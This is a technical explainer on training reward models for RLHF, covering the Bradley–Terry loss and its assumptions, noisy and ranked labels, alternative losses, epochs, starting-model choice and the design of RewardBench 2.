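If PPO used the values in the second row as advantages, it would make both responses to prompt 1 more likely, including the worse one, and both responses to prompt 2 less likely. PPO's value function prevents this if it learns to predict about 5.4 for prompt 1 and −1.6 for prompt 2. Any error in the predicted offset adds noise to the advantages. GRPO subtracts each prompt's mean reward, so the offset cancels exactly.

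Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the rewards by a single constant for all prompts. This corrects the overall level but leaves the differences between prompts in place. Dividing by the standard deviation of a mixed batch can do harm, because it can shrink meaningful gaps. In the example, the standard deviation is 3.5, nearly all of it from the offsets, and dividing by it shrinks the meaningful gap from 0.8 to 0.23.

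Unlike the offset, the scale of the scores matters, because doubling every gap changes the predicted preferences. But a gap measures how reliably labellers agree, not how much better one response is. If 99% of labellers reject an answer because of an obvious typo, the gap is log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6. If only 60% reject a program because of a serious bug, the gap is 0.4. A policy trained on these scores gains far more reward by avoiding the typo than by avoiding the bug.

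### Noisy labels and the best gap

Suppose 73% of people prefer response A to response B. Labels for A push the gap up with force 1 − σ(gap), and labels for B push it down with force σ(gap). The two balance when

0.73 · (1 − σ(gap)) = 0.27 · σ(gap)

which holds when σ(gap) = 0.73, so the best gap is log(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the general result: training adjusts the predicted preferences until they match the rates at which people chose each response.

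Widening the gap further increases the loss. The average loss over many labellers is 0.58 at a gap of 0.99. At a gap of 3 it is 0.86, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives both responses the same score. RM accuracy is 73% at both gaps because the model scores A higher in each case, so developers have to track the loss on held-out pairs to detect overconfidence.

The balance also requires many labels for the same pair, but most preference datasets have only one. If that label favours A, the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give a minimal example in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. Three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. There is a 27% chance that the single label favours the third response. In that case, the best fit to the data puts the third response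 infinitely far above the first, and a policy trained on the fitted scores learns to produce the third response, whose true score is 0.

Zhu and colleagues call this the root cause of both overfitting in reward models and overoptimisation. The example shows that it can cause both, but in the example each response's score can change independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same weights, so it cannot easily widen one gap without changing thousands of others. On the first pass through the data, the model can lower the loss most easily by learning patterns that hold across many pairs, and the noise in individual labels partly averages out. With repeated passes, it can start to memorise individual pairs, and the gaps then grow as they do in the example.

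*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested how well such averaging works. The experiment drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model and kept them fixed during training. In 33.6% of them, the lower-scoring response was marked as preferred. The results followed the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels, though slightly less closely. The paper's theory predicts this, but only with more comparisons than the noiseless case needs.

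### Training on ranked lists

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Each of InstructGPT's rankings covered four to nine responses and so contained 6 to 36 pairs.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. With nine responses, each appears in eight pairs, so a single pass can use the same text for eight separate updates. They instead put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses:

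L = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) · Σ log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking. The overfitting stopped, and both accuracy and loss on held-out data improved a great deal. It was also much cheaper. The model scores each of the nine responses once and reuses the scores in all 36 pairs, where running each pair separately would take 72 forward passes. The division by the number of pairs gives every prompt equal weight. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

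The gradient of this loss has a simple form. The upward push on a response's score is

(pairs it won − pairs the model expected it to win) / (number of pairs in the ranking)

If the top-ranked of nine responses wins all eight of its pairs, but its predicted win probabilities add up to only 6.2, the loss gradient pushes its reward up by (8 − 6.2)/36 = 0.05, where 36 is the total number of pairs.

Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs, and treating those pairs as separate labels overstates how much information the labeller gave. Thirty-six independent choices could carry 36 bits, but nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders, which is 18.5 bits. Fang and colleagues describe splitting a ranking into pairs this way as a deliberate simplification, in which statisticians treat dependent comparisons as independent. Other losses model the whole ranking directly.

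### How many passes through the data

Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models tended to overfit after one epoch (one full pass through the data). Training for one epoch became the norm, and Lambert still describes it as the most common practice.

Malik and colleagues tested the rule by training 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs. They scored the models on RewardBench 2, which mostly requires a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. They then took the best run for each of 18 combinations of starting model and training data, and eight of those runs had trained for two epochs.

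The first experiments show how the result depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The Tulu model is an openly released SFT model with 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen model is a chat model with 7 billion. The Tulu dataset has 270,000 pairs, and the Skywork dataset has 80,000.

| Starting model, dataset | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
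| Tulu, Tulu | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu, Tulu | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu, Tulu | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu, Skywork | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen, Tulu | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

At the two lower learning rates, a second epoch always improved results, by 0.3 to 3.5 points, and a third never improved on the second. At the highest rate, every extra epoch made results worse. The number of epochs looks like a setting to tune together with the learning rate, and the near-even split among the 18 best runs supports this.

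Ouyang and colleagues may still be right about their own models, because they used a different starting model and different data, and judged overfitting partly by the loss on held-out pairs. RewardBench 2 mainly measures accuracy, so a second epoch could raise a model's score there while also making the gaps between the rewards it assigns too wide.

Malik and colleagues also tested how training the reward model for more epochs affected best-of-16 sampling and PPO. At the highest learning rate, going from one epoch to three lowered the average best-of-16 score from 51.5 to 48.0. The PPO policies scored about the same with either reward model, averaging 60.7 with the one-epoch model and 60.2 with the three-epoch model, up from 54.1 before PPO. But they reported the best checkpoint from each PPO setup, so the comparison wouldn't show whether a policy peaked and then got worse.

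### What the model assumes about people

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response to a prompt has a score on a single scale, and that the gap between two scores determines how often labellers prefer one response to the other. Preferences must then be transitive, and the rates for A over B and B over C determine the rate for A over C. If labellers prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time, each gap is about 0.8. The gap between A and C is therefore about 1.6, and the model predicts that labellers prefer A to C 83% of the time. Nine responses to a prompt have 36 pairwise preference rates, which the model must fit with only eight independent gaps.

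A group can break this rule even if every member is consistent. Suppose three labellers rank three responses, best first, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although two-thirds of the labellers agree on each one.

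A single scale also doesn't show why labellers disagree. A reward gap of 0.4 between responses A and B may mean that every labeller is slightly more inclined to choose A, or that 60% strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. The policy receives the same reward in both cases, and it may learn to satisfy the larger group every time.

The Bradley-Terry model behind the loss does not allow ties. A labeller who finds two responses equally good still has to choose one, and the loss treats that arbitrary choice like any other label. Each such label trains the reward model to score one response above the other, though these effects cancel out over many such pairs. Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model to handle ties, and some newer losses relax its other assumptions.

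### When the estimates are reliable

Even when the assumptions hold, the data may not determine finite scores. In 1957 Lester Ford proved that a finite best fit exists only if, for every way of dividing the competitors into two groups, some member of each group has beaten a member of the other. Preference data nearly always fails this condition. The top response in a ranked list never loses, so its best-fitting score is infinite. The best-fitting score gap is also infinite for any pair with only one label. A real reward model's scores stay finite because the model uses the same weights to score every response and training stops early.

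Fang and colleagues review results showing that in ordinary tournaments with n players and randomly chosen matches, every estimated score converges to its true value as n grows, even if each player meets only about log n opponents, which is roughly the minimum needed to keep all the players connected. These results do not carry over directly to reward models, where most responses appear in only one pair or list and a network has to predict scores for text outside its training data.

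Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, studied that case. They bounded the regret, which is how much true reward is lost by picking the response that the learned model scores highest. If the true reward is bounded and smooth, the main term in their bound shrinks with the number of pairs N in proportion to

N^( −b / ((d + 2b)(3 − 2a)) )

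Here d is the number of input dimensions, b measures how smooth the true reward is, and a runs from 0 to 1 and measures how clearly people prefer the best response to the alternatives. With d = 10 and b = 2, halving this term takes about 128 times as many pairs when preferences are as clear as possible (a close to 1), and about 2 million times as many when clear preferences aren't guaranteed (a = 0). This suggests that clear comparisons are much more useful than ambiguous ones. We can't use the bound to predict how much data a real reward model needs, because the input has thousands of dimensions and the proof covers simple feed-forward networks, not transformers.

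The assumption that rewards are bounded appears throughout this work because the sigmoid is nearly flat at large reward gaps. A gap of 6 predicts a preference of 99.75%, and a gap of 9 predicts 99.99%. Distinguishing the two would take thousands of labels on similar pairs, so preference data determines small gaps well and large ones poorly. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) avoids the flat part of the curve by assuming that all true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The sum of squared errors in the estimated gaps over all training pairs then stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of pairs, so the average error per pair falls towards zero as the data grows. The limit applies only to the pairs that labellers compared, and errors can be much larger on the new kinds of response that a policy produces during training.

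## What do other training losses change?

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only which response won in each preference pair. Many proposed replacements also use other information that labellers recorded, such as the strength of a preference or a rating of each response. Others drop the assumption that every response has one score. Most of the evidence about these replacements is RM accuracy on RewardBench, and only a few experiments go on to train a policy.

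### Margins for stronger preferences

Meta's labellers marked each preference on a four-point scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure", and the ordinary loss treats all four alike. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a loss that subtracts a margin m, larger for stronger preferences:

L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m )

With a margin m, the chosen response's score must exceed the rejected response's by more than m before the loss becomes small. The chosen and rejected goldfish poems scored 1.2 and 0.4, which gives an ordinary loss of 0.371. With a margin of 1, the loss is −log σ(−0.2), or 0.798, and the size of the gradient on each score rises from 0.31 to 0.55.

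Meta tested two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model. The table gives RM accuracy in per cent.

| Margins, strongest to weakest preference | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

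Adding a margin to the ranking loss raised accuracy on the clearest pairs by up to 1.6 points and barely changed average accuracy. Meta considered the clearest pairs the most important for improving the policy, but it did not compare policies trained with and without margins.

Adding a margin also means that the gap between two scores no longer gives the correct probability that labellers prefer one response. If 73% of labellers prefer one response, the ordinary loss is lowest at a gap of 0.99, which predicts 73%. With a margin of 1 on every label, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.64, which predicts 84%. On Meta's test set, the scores moved towards two extremes, more so with larger margins, and Meta warned that PPO can be sensitive to this shift. Wider gaps also weaken the KL penalty, just as a smaller β would. Before PPO, Meta rescaled its scores to a standard mean and spread, partly to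 keep them in balance with that penalty. Rescaling corrects the overall spread but doesn't remove the two clusters.

Meta removed the margin from its next reward model because the benefit shrank as the preference data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes a continuous margin, computed from an estimate of how strong each preference is, that improved preference modelling when applied to all the data. On the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences, the margin added little by itself because the model already separated them widely. It worked much better there when combined with soft labels, which replace the target of 100% with a lower probability. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) instead adjusts the margin according to the reward model's confidence,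 and reports better accuracy and downstream performance.

Nvidia researchers found a simpler way to use the same ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved m outside the logarithm:

L = −m · log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here m is 1, 2 or 3, and scaling the loss has the same effect as repeating a strong preference two or three times in the dataset. For strong preferences, the scaled loss is lower than the margin loss when the model ranks the pair correctly, and higher when the model gets it badly wrong. If labellers call a response much better (m = 3) and the model scores it 1 point higher than the other response, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model scores it 3 points lower, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15. The scaled loss also puts less relative weight on slight preferences, where labelling errors are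 more common.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on 6,766 pairs scored 91.5% on RewardBench with either the ordinary loss or the margin loss, and 92.7% with the scaled loss. The team used RewardBench scores to choose a checkpoint from each run, so a gap of about one point is weak evidence that the scaled loss is better. Nvidia nevertheless adopted the scaled loss for the follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

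Any advantage disappeared when the team used the three losses to train policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies a ranking loss to the policy itself and needs no separate reward model. On Arena Hard, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of nearly three points either way.

### Other shapes for the pairwise loss

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison of losses on one model and one dataset in *Skywork-Reward*. They trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model on the 80,000 Skywork pairs with each of eight losses. In the table, z is the chosen score minus the rejected score, and the last two columns give percentage accuracy on all of RewardBench and on its Chat category.

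| Loss | Formula | Overall | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −log σ(z) | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| With temperature | −log σ(z/T) | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Focal | −(1 − σ(z))^γ · log σ(z) | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2·max(σ(z) − 0.5, 0))^γ · log σ(z) | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − z) | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| Tempered log | (1 − σ(z)^(1−t)) / (1 − t), t negative | 92.9 | 96.4 |
| Margin squared error | (z − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 |
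| Cross-entropy | −log σ(r_c) − log(1 − σ(r_r)) | 87.6 | 74.9 |

The focal losses reduce the contribution of pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so training concentrates even more on hard ones. The tempered log has an upper limit, which reduces the influence of pairs that the model gets badly wrong, including mislabelled ones. The hinge loss is zero once the gap reaches m, and the squared error also penalizes gaps larger than m. Both therefore keep the gap from growing without limit, which training on a single label per pair otherwise encourages.

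None of these changes raised the overall score. The temperature version gives a rough idea of the noise. A reward head can cancel T by multiplying its weights by the same number, so this is the ordinary loss in different units, yet Chat accuracy differed by 1.5 points. The differences among the top five losses are smaller than that. Liu and colleagues measured only RewardBench accuracy, which doesn't depend on the size of the reward gaps, so a loss that controls the gaps could still help a policy without raising it.

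### Losses over whole lists

Ziegler and colleagues did not use pairs at all. Their labellers picked the best of four responses, and the loss was a softmax over the four scores:

L = −log( e^r_b / Σ_i e^r_i )

where b is the response the labeller picked. With two responses this is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss. If four poems score 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.5 and the labeller picks the first, the model gave that choice a probability of 0.52, and the loss is 0.66. The gradient pushes the first score up by 0.48 and divides an equal downward push among the other three, with the largest share, 0.23, on the poem that scored 0.4.

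The Plackett–Luce model extends this to a full ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For K responses in ranked order, the probability is

P = Π_{j=1}^{K−1} e^r_j / ( e^r_j + … + e^r_K )

If the labeller ranks the four poems in the order of their scores, the three choices have probabilities of 0.52, 0.48 and 0.62. Their product is 0.155, which gives a loss of 1.86. A model that scores every poem the same would give this ranking a probability of 1/24, or 0.042. InstructGPT's loss instead averages over the six pairs as if they were separate labels, although the comparisons are dependent.

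Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared a loss on the full ranking with a loss that splits each ranking into pairs, assuming the true reward is a linear function of known features. If people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model, both methods converge on the true reward as the data grows. The full-ranking loss is asymptotically more efficient, so with enough data it gives a smaller error from the same rankings. This result applies only to errors in the estimated reward, and it does not cover transformers that learn their own features.

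The same paper shows that a better reward estimate may not produce a good policy. Even under these assumptions, maximising the estimate can fail, because it may be far too high for responses unlike those in the data. Maximising a pessimistic estimate, which scores each response at the low end of its plausible range, gives better policies when the data covers good responses well enough.

Plackett–Luce also adds an assumption that training on pairs doesn't need. Under this assumption, known as Luce's choice axiom, the relative odds of choosing A or B stay the same whatever else is on the list. Fang and colleagues mention the standard objection, the red bus–blue bus problem. Suppose labellers are evenly divided between poems A and B, and the list also includes a near-copy of B. Plackett–Luce predicts that A will be ranked first a third of the time, but A should still come first about half the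 time, because the labellers who preferred it still do. Samples from one policy are often very similar, so this problem is realistic for reward models.

### Regression on ratings

If labellers rate each response separately, a reward model can learn to predict the rating s directly:

L = ( r(x, y) − s )²

Training a reward model to predict ratings removes the arbitrary zero point. Wang and colleagues used helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, so a score near 4 means a response is close to perfectly helpful, whatever the prompt. Their best ranking model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be rejected as chosen. With predicted ratings, a developer can filter a dataset by a fixed threshold.

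Public datasets had either ratings or preferences, so nobody could compare the two methods fairly until 2024, when Wang and colleagues collected both from labellers for the same prompts and responses. The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in ratings. But when two responses had the same rating, labellers consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

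Regression on helpfulness scored 93.0% on RewardBench, close to the 92.7% of the scaled ranking loss. The two methods worked better together. When the team trained on ratings first and then continued on preferences with the scaled loss, the score rose to 93.7%. Two further runs help explain why:

- With pairs derived from the ratings in place of the separately collected preferences, the second stage reached 92.9%, no better than regression alone. The improvement therefore came from the new labels and not from the ranking loss as such.
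- With the stages in reverse order, the score was 92.2%. Ranking had left the model with scores of roughly −35 to 5, so the regression stage began with enormous errors.

The policy results are harder to interpret. PPO against the combined reward model, whose weights had been adjusted slightly further, raised the policy's Arena Hard score from 55.7 to 58.6. PPO against an older regression model lowered it to 49.3. But the older model also started from a weaker model and was trained without preference data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the loss.

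A larger comparison favours regression much more strongly. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same two sets of labels to train reward models from 40 chat models of up to about 10 billion parameters. Regression did better on 37 of them, and it averaged 75.6% on RewardBench, compared with 62.6% for the Bradley–Terry loss. The paper suggests that the gap narrows for stronger starting models, which would fit the near-tie at 70 billion parameters. Its own results support this only weakly, since the gap was 10 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but 16 points for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 28 points for the 10-billion-parameter Falcon 3.

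The more likely explanation is that many of the ranking runs went wrong. The paper reports more overfitting and instability with the Bradley–Terry loss, and a 10-billion-parameter model's score of 58% is not far above guessing. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 68.7% with that loss, whereas Liu and colleagues reached 92.5% with the same starting model and loss on 80,000 pairs. Regression therefore appears safer for a smaller model trained on about 7,000 pairs, but the comparison is weak evidence about which loss is better with more data.

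### Classifying single responses

The cross-entropy loss at the bottom of the Skywork table trains the model to classify each response separately, labeling chosen responses "good" and rejected ones "bad". Scores of 0.4 for the chosen response and −0.4 for the rejected one give a loss of 1.03, while scores of 5.8 and 5.0 give a loss of 5.01. The Bradley–Terry loss would be 0.371 for both pairs, because it depends only on the gap between the scores. Classification therefore fixes the zero point, as regression does, but needs no ratings.

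A reward model can also be trained as a classifier that predicts whether a single response was chosen or rejected. If chosen responses tend to be better than rejected ones, the classifier's confidence that a response was chosen should rise with quality. That is enough for best-of-N to select the best response, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. Training on single examples also allows the use of any off-the-shelf classifier. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), classification generally outperformed the Bradley–Terry loss on two preference datasets, over five runs with different random seeds. An existing reward model provided the gold-standard scores.

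Liu and colleagues found the opposite, a drop of 6.2 points that came mostly from Chat, where accuracy fell from 95.8% to 74.9%. On Safety, classification did better than the Bradley–Terry loss, at 94.0% to 92.0%. The difference between the categories may come from what "rejected" means in each. In the safety data, the rejected response is usually wrong in itself, because it complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. In the rest of the data, it may be a good answer that lost to a better one, and it may be better than the chosen answer to some other prompt. A classifier is still trained to label it bad. The Bradley–Terry loss avoids this problem because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

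### Predicting a distribution of scores

A single score cannot distinguish a mediocre response from one that people disagree about. Distributional reward models instead predict a probability for each score in a range.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* does this without a reward head. A prompt asks the language model to rate a response from 1 to 9, and the probabilities of the nine digit tokens, rescaled to sum to one, become the distribution. Training on a preference pair then maximises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response:

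P(y_c preferred) = Σ_s p_c(s) · [ p_r(1) + … + p_r(s − 1) ]

On a scale of 1 to 3, the chosen response might have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the three ratings, and the rejected response 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The chosen response gets the higher rating if it scores 2 and the rejected response scores 1, or if it scores 3 and the rejected response scores 1 or 2. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.57, so the loss is −log 0.57 ≈ 0.56. Ties count as failures, so training moves the two distributions apart. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which every distribution is a Gumbel curve of the same fixed shape.

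Switching the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model back to the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark. This is one of the few recent comparisons that hold the model fixed, and the effect is modest. On a separate test of role-playing, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 with the Bradley–Terry loss, 67.9 with a margin added, and 68.1 with the ordinal loss, so adding a margin gave nearly all of the ordinal loss's benefit.

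Labels of absolute quality helped more, raising the role-playing score to 70.2. People also mark each response as good, normal or bad, and training shifts the model's probability towards ratings of 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3, respectively. Expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 26.7% for the original Qwen model to 10.6% after ordinal training and 5.2% with the quality labels.

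A distribution over ratings can have two peaks, one for labellers who like a response and one for those who do not. However, the reward is usually the distribution's average, and best-of-N sampling or policy training would use only that number. A response that half the labellers rate 9 and half rate 1 therefore gets the same reward as one that everybody rates 5. Using the most probable rating instead lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because it produced many ties.

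Quantile regression, which Nicolai Dorka applied to reward models in 2024, describes the distribution of ratings by its percentiles. For the 90th percentile, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The total loss is lowest when 90% of the ratings fall below the prediction. Several outputs, each trained for a different percentile, together describe the whole distribution. A developer could use a low percentile as the reward to train the policy to avoid responses that some people strongly dislike.

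### Preferences that form a cycle

All the losses so far assign each response a score, or a distribution that is later reduced to one, so none can represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model can do so if it gives each response two numbers, a and b, and computes the log-odds of a preference from both:

log-odds(y₁ preferred to y₂) = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If A, B and C lie at equal angles on a circle of radius 0.89 around the origin, the log-odds are 0.69 at each step of the cycle, so the model predicts a two-thirds majority each time, as in the earlier example of three labellers. In 2024, Liu and colleagues described a method of this general kind, which compares responses by their similarity in a latent space.

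A network can also read both responses together and output a preference directly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* quotes results for two 27-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek, one that reads pairs and one that gives each response an ordinary Bradley–Terry score. The pairwise model was 5.4 points better on RewardBench, but 2.5 points worse on a benchmark of human preferences and 1.9 points worse on a benchmark of correctness. These tests can't show much about preference cycles, because each comparison has one fixed winner.

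Giving up the single score makes the reward model harder to use. Finding the best of 16 responses takes 16 scores with an ordinary reward model, but 120 comparisons if every pair must be compared separately. When preferences form a cycle, no response is best. A developer can reward each response for its average win rate against the others, but this turns the preferences back into a single score, and in the example all three responses get the same one. Alternatively, the developer can look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy gives each response a third of the time.

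### Terms that preserve the language model

Some researchers add a second term to the ranking loss. One reason is that the first updates from the ranking loss may damage features the model learned in pretraining. A new reward head starts with random weights w, and the gradient on the hidden state of the chosen response is −(1 − σ(z)) · w, so these updates push the hidden states in a random direction.

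The usual remedy is to keep the unembedding layer next to the reward head and continue training the model to generate text:

L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) − λ · log π(y_c | x)

where π(y_c | x) is the probability that the unembedding layer gives to the chosen response. Both outputs depend on the same hidden states, so these have to remain useful for language while they become useful for scoring. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model, this means keeping another 525 million weights in memory during training. Developers can discard them afterwards.

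Askell and colleagues used this kind of term in their preference-model pretraining and, according to *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023), found that it made the reward models transfer better to new preference data. Rui Yang and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary reward-model training in 2024 and called it hidden-state regularisation. Liu and colleagues credit the method with better generalisation and a lower risk of overoptimisation, which would make it one of the few changes to the loss that benefit the policy. But keeping the hidden states close to those of the starting model also preserves any biases in the original states.

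### Terms that fix the zero point

The ranking loss leaves each prompt with an arbitrary offset, and a small extra term can remove most of it:

λ · ( r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r) )²

This term is zero when the two scores sum to zero. For scores of 5.8 and 5.0 with λ at 0.01, it adds 1.17 to the loss and pushes both scores down with a gradient of 0.22. Because the gradient is the same for both scores, the term does not directly change the gap between them.

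Only PPO can benefit from centring the scores, because its value function no longer has to learn the offsets. Centred scores still have no absolute meaning, because a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones are both centred on zero.

A reward model's scores have a meaningful zero point only if its training labels carry absolute information, not just comparisons. Meta needed such a zero point for *Llama 2* because it trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and PPO used the safety score whenever that score, converted to a probability, fell below 0.15. Meta therefore added an auxiliary safety loss to the ranking loss. At a threshold of 0.5, this raised the share of unsafe responses the safety model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%, while its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%.

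Reward models can also be trained on comparisons between responses to different prompts, which provide information about how responses rank across prompts. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, reward models trained on such comparisons outperformed those trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The advantage was significant when the responses to each prompt were very similar, because a model learns little from comparing two nearly identical responses. Human labellers might find comparisons across prompts difficult, as they would have to judge, for example, whether a poem answers its prompt better than a program answers a different one.

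## Which model should a reward model start from, and must it match the policy?

The choice of starting model seemed to matter little for the reward model in OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues started their final reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 already fine-tuned on nine public datasets, for tasks such as answering questions about a passage. They say they chose it mostly for "historical reasons" and report similar results starting from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model.

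Those three checkpoints were similar because they shared the same pretraining and InstructGPT's SFT dataset was small. Post-training has grown much larger since then. Chang and colleagues ran three epochs of SFT on 9 million examples before reinforcement learning. Developers can also choose from dozens of openly released models, which also differ in pretraining. Recent comparisons have found gaps of more than 10 percentage points in RM accuracy between starting models of similar size.

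### Forty starting models on the same data

In December 2024, half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench had started from Meta's Llama 3 family. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* compared 40 models, mainly to test this default, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. In each of three size groups, the best model scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench than the Llama model.

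These are relative gains. With regression on ratings, Gemma 2 9B scored 88.1% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.2%, a difference of 4.9 points, or 6%. The gap was widest among the smallest models, where Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 78.6% and Llama 3.2 1B scored 67.8%, a 16% gain that is slightly above the paper's headline figure. Size doesn't fully explain these differences, because Qwen2.5 7B scored 86.5%, more than Llama 3.1 8B, with fewer parameters.

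The generation of the starting model mattered as much as the family. Three generations of Qwen at about 7 billion parameters, all released in 2024, scored 75.2%, 81.0% and 86.5%. But Llama 3 8B scored 84.3%, a point above the newer Llama 3.1 8B. All 40 models date from 2023 or 2024, so the ranking of families helps little in choosing among current models.

Trying every candidate takes a lot of compute, and these experiments used about 4,500 GPU-hours. The paper therefore looked for properties that predict which models make good reward models. Scores on many standard benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with RewardBench scores. The best single predictor was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool language models. But a high correlation across 40 models can still leave errors at the top of the ranking, which is the part a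 developer cares about, and no single benchmark reliably identified the best few starting models.

A regression on several properties did better than the best single benchmark. It kept five of them: two coding benchmarks, a hate speech detection test, a test of following precise instructions, and the number of parameters. Its lists of the top five to ten models overlapped with the true lists by 18% more, on average, than that benchmark's lists did. Adding estimates of how familiar each model was with five kinds of text, such as code and books, cut the average prediction error from 3.2% to 1.7%.

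The paper fitted the final regression to all 40 models and measured the overlap on the same 40, so the overlap would probably be lower on new models. The five predictors also closely match RewardBench's own categories, which include coding, safety and chat, so a developer who needs a reward model for other skills would probably need other predictors. The paper trained no policies, so these results concern only reward model accuracy.

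### How RewardBench 2 tests a reward model

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than its predecessor and to say more about how reward models perform in use. It has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased prompts from real users' conversations with language models, and the team checked that none overlapped with 20 benchmarks that developers commonly use to test policies. In five of the six domains, a reward model sees one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%:

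- **Factuality** (475 prompts). The wrong responses contain errors, some of them subtle. Two language models judged each response, and the team dropped the cases where they disagreed, about 30% of the total.
- **Precise instruction following** (160 prompts). Each prompt carries a constraint that a program can check, such as answering without the letter "u". All four responses come from the same model, so that their general quality is similar.
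- **Mathematics** (183 prompts). The questions range from school geometry to university calculus, and the team checked every answer by hand.
- **Safety** (450 prompts). The right response declines a harmful request, at least in part, and the three wrong ones comply.
- **Focus** (495 prompts). The wrong responses answer a slightly different question. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong response covers the long-term environmental effects.
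- **Ties** (102 prompts). These have several right answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow".

The score for ties depends on whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model gives the right answers "red" and "green" 3.0 and 2.6, and the wrong answer "brown" 1.0. The right answers differ by 0.4, and the lower of them beats the wrong answer by 1.6, so the model passes. If "green" scored 1.2, the order would still be correct, but the two equally good answers would differ by 1.8, while the gap between "green" and "brown" would be only 0.2.

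The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

### What carries over from the starting model

Malik and colleagues trained reward models with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, varying the starting model, the preference data and the training settings. Combining the Tulu and Skywork datasets gave the best average score for every starting model that they trained on each dataset alone and on both together.

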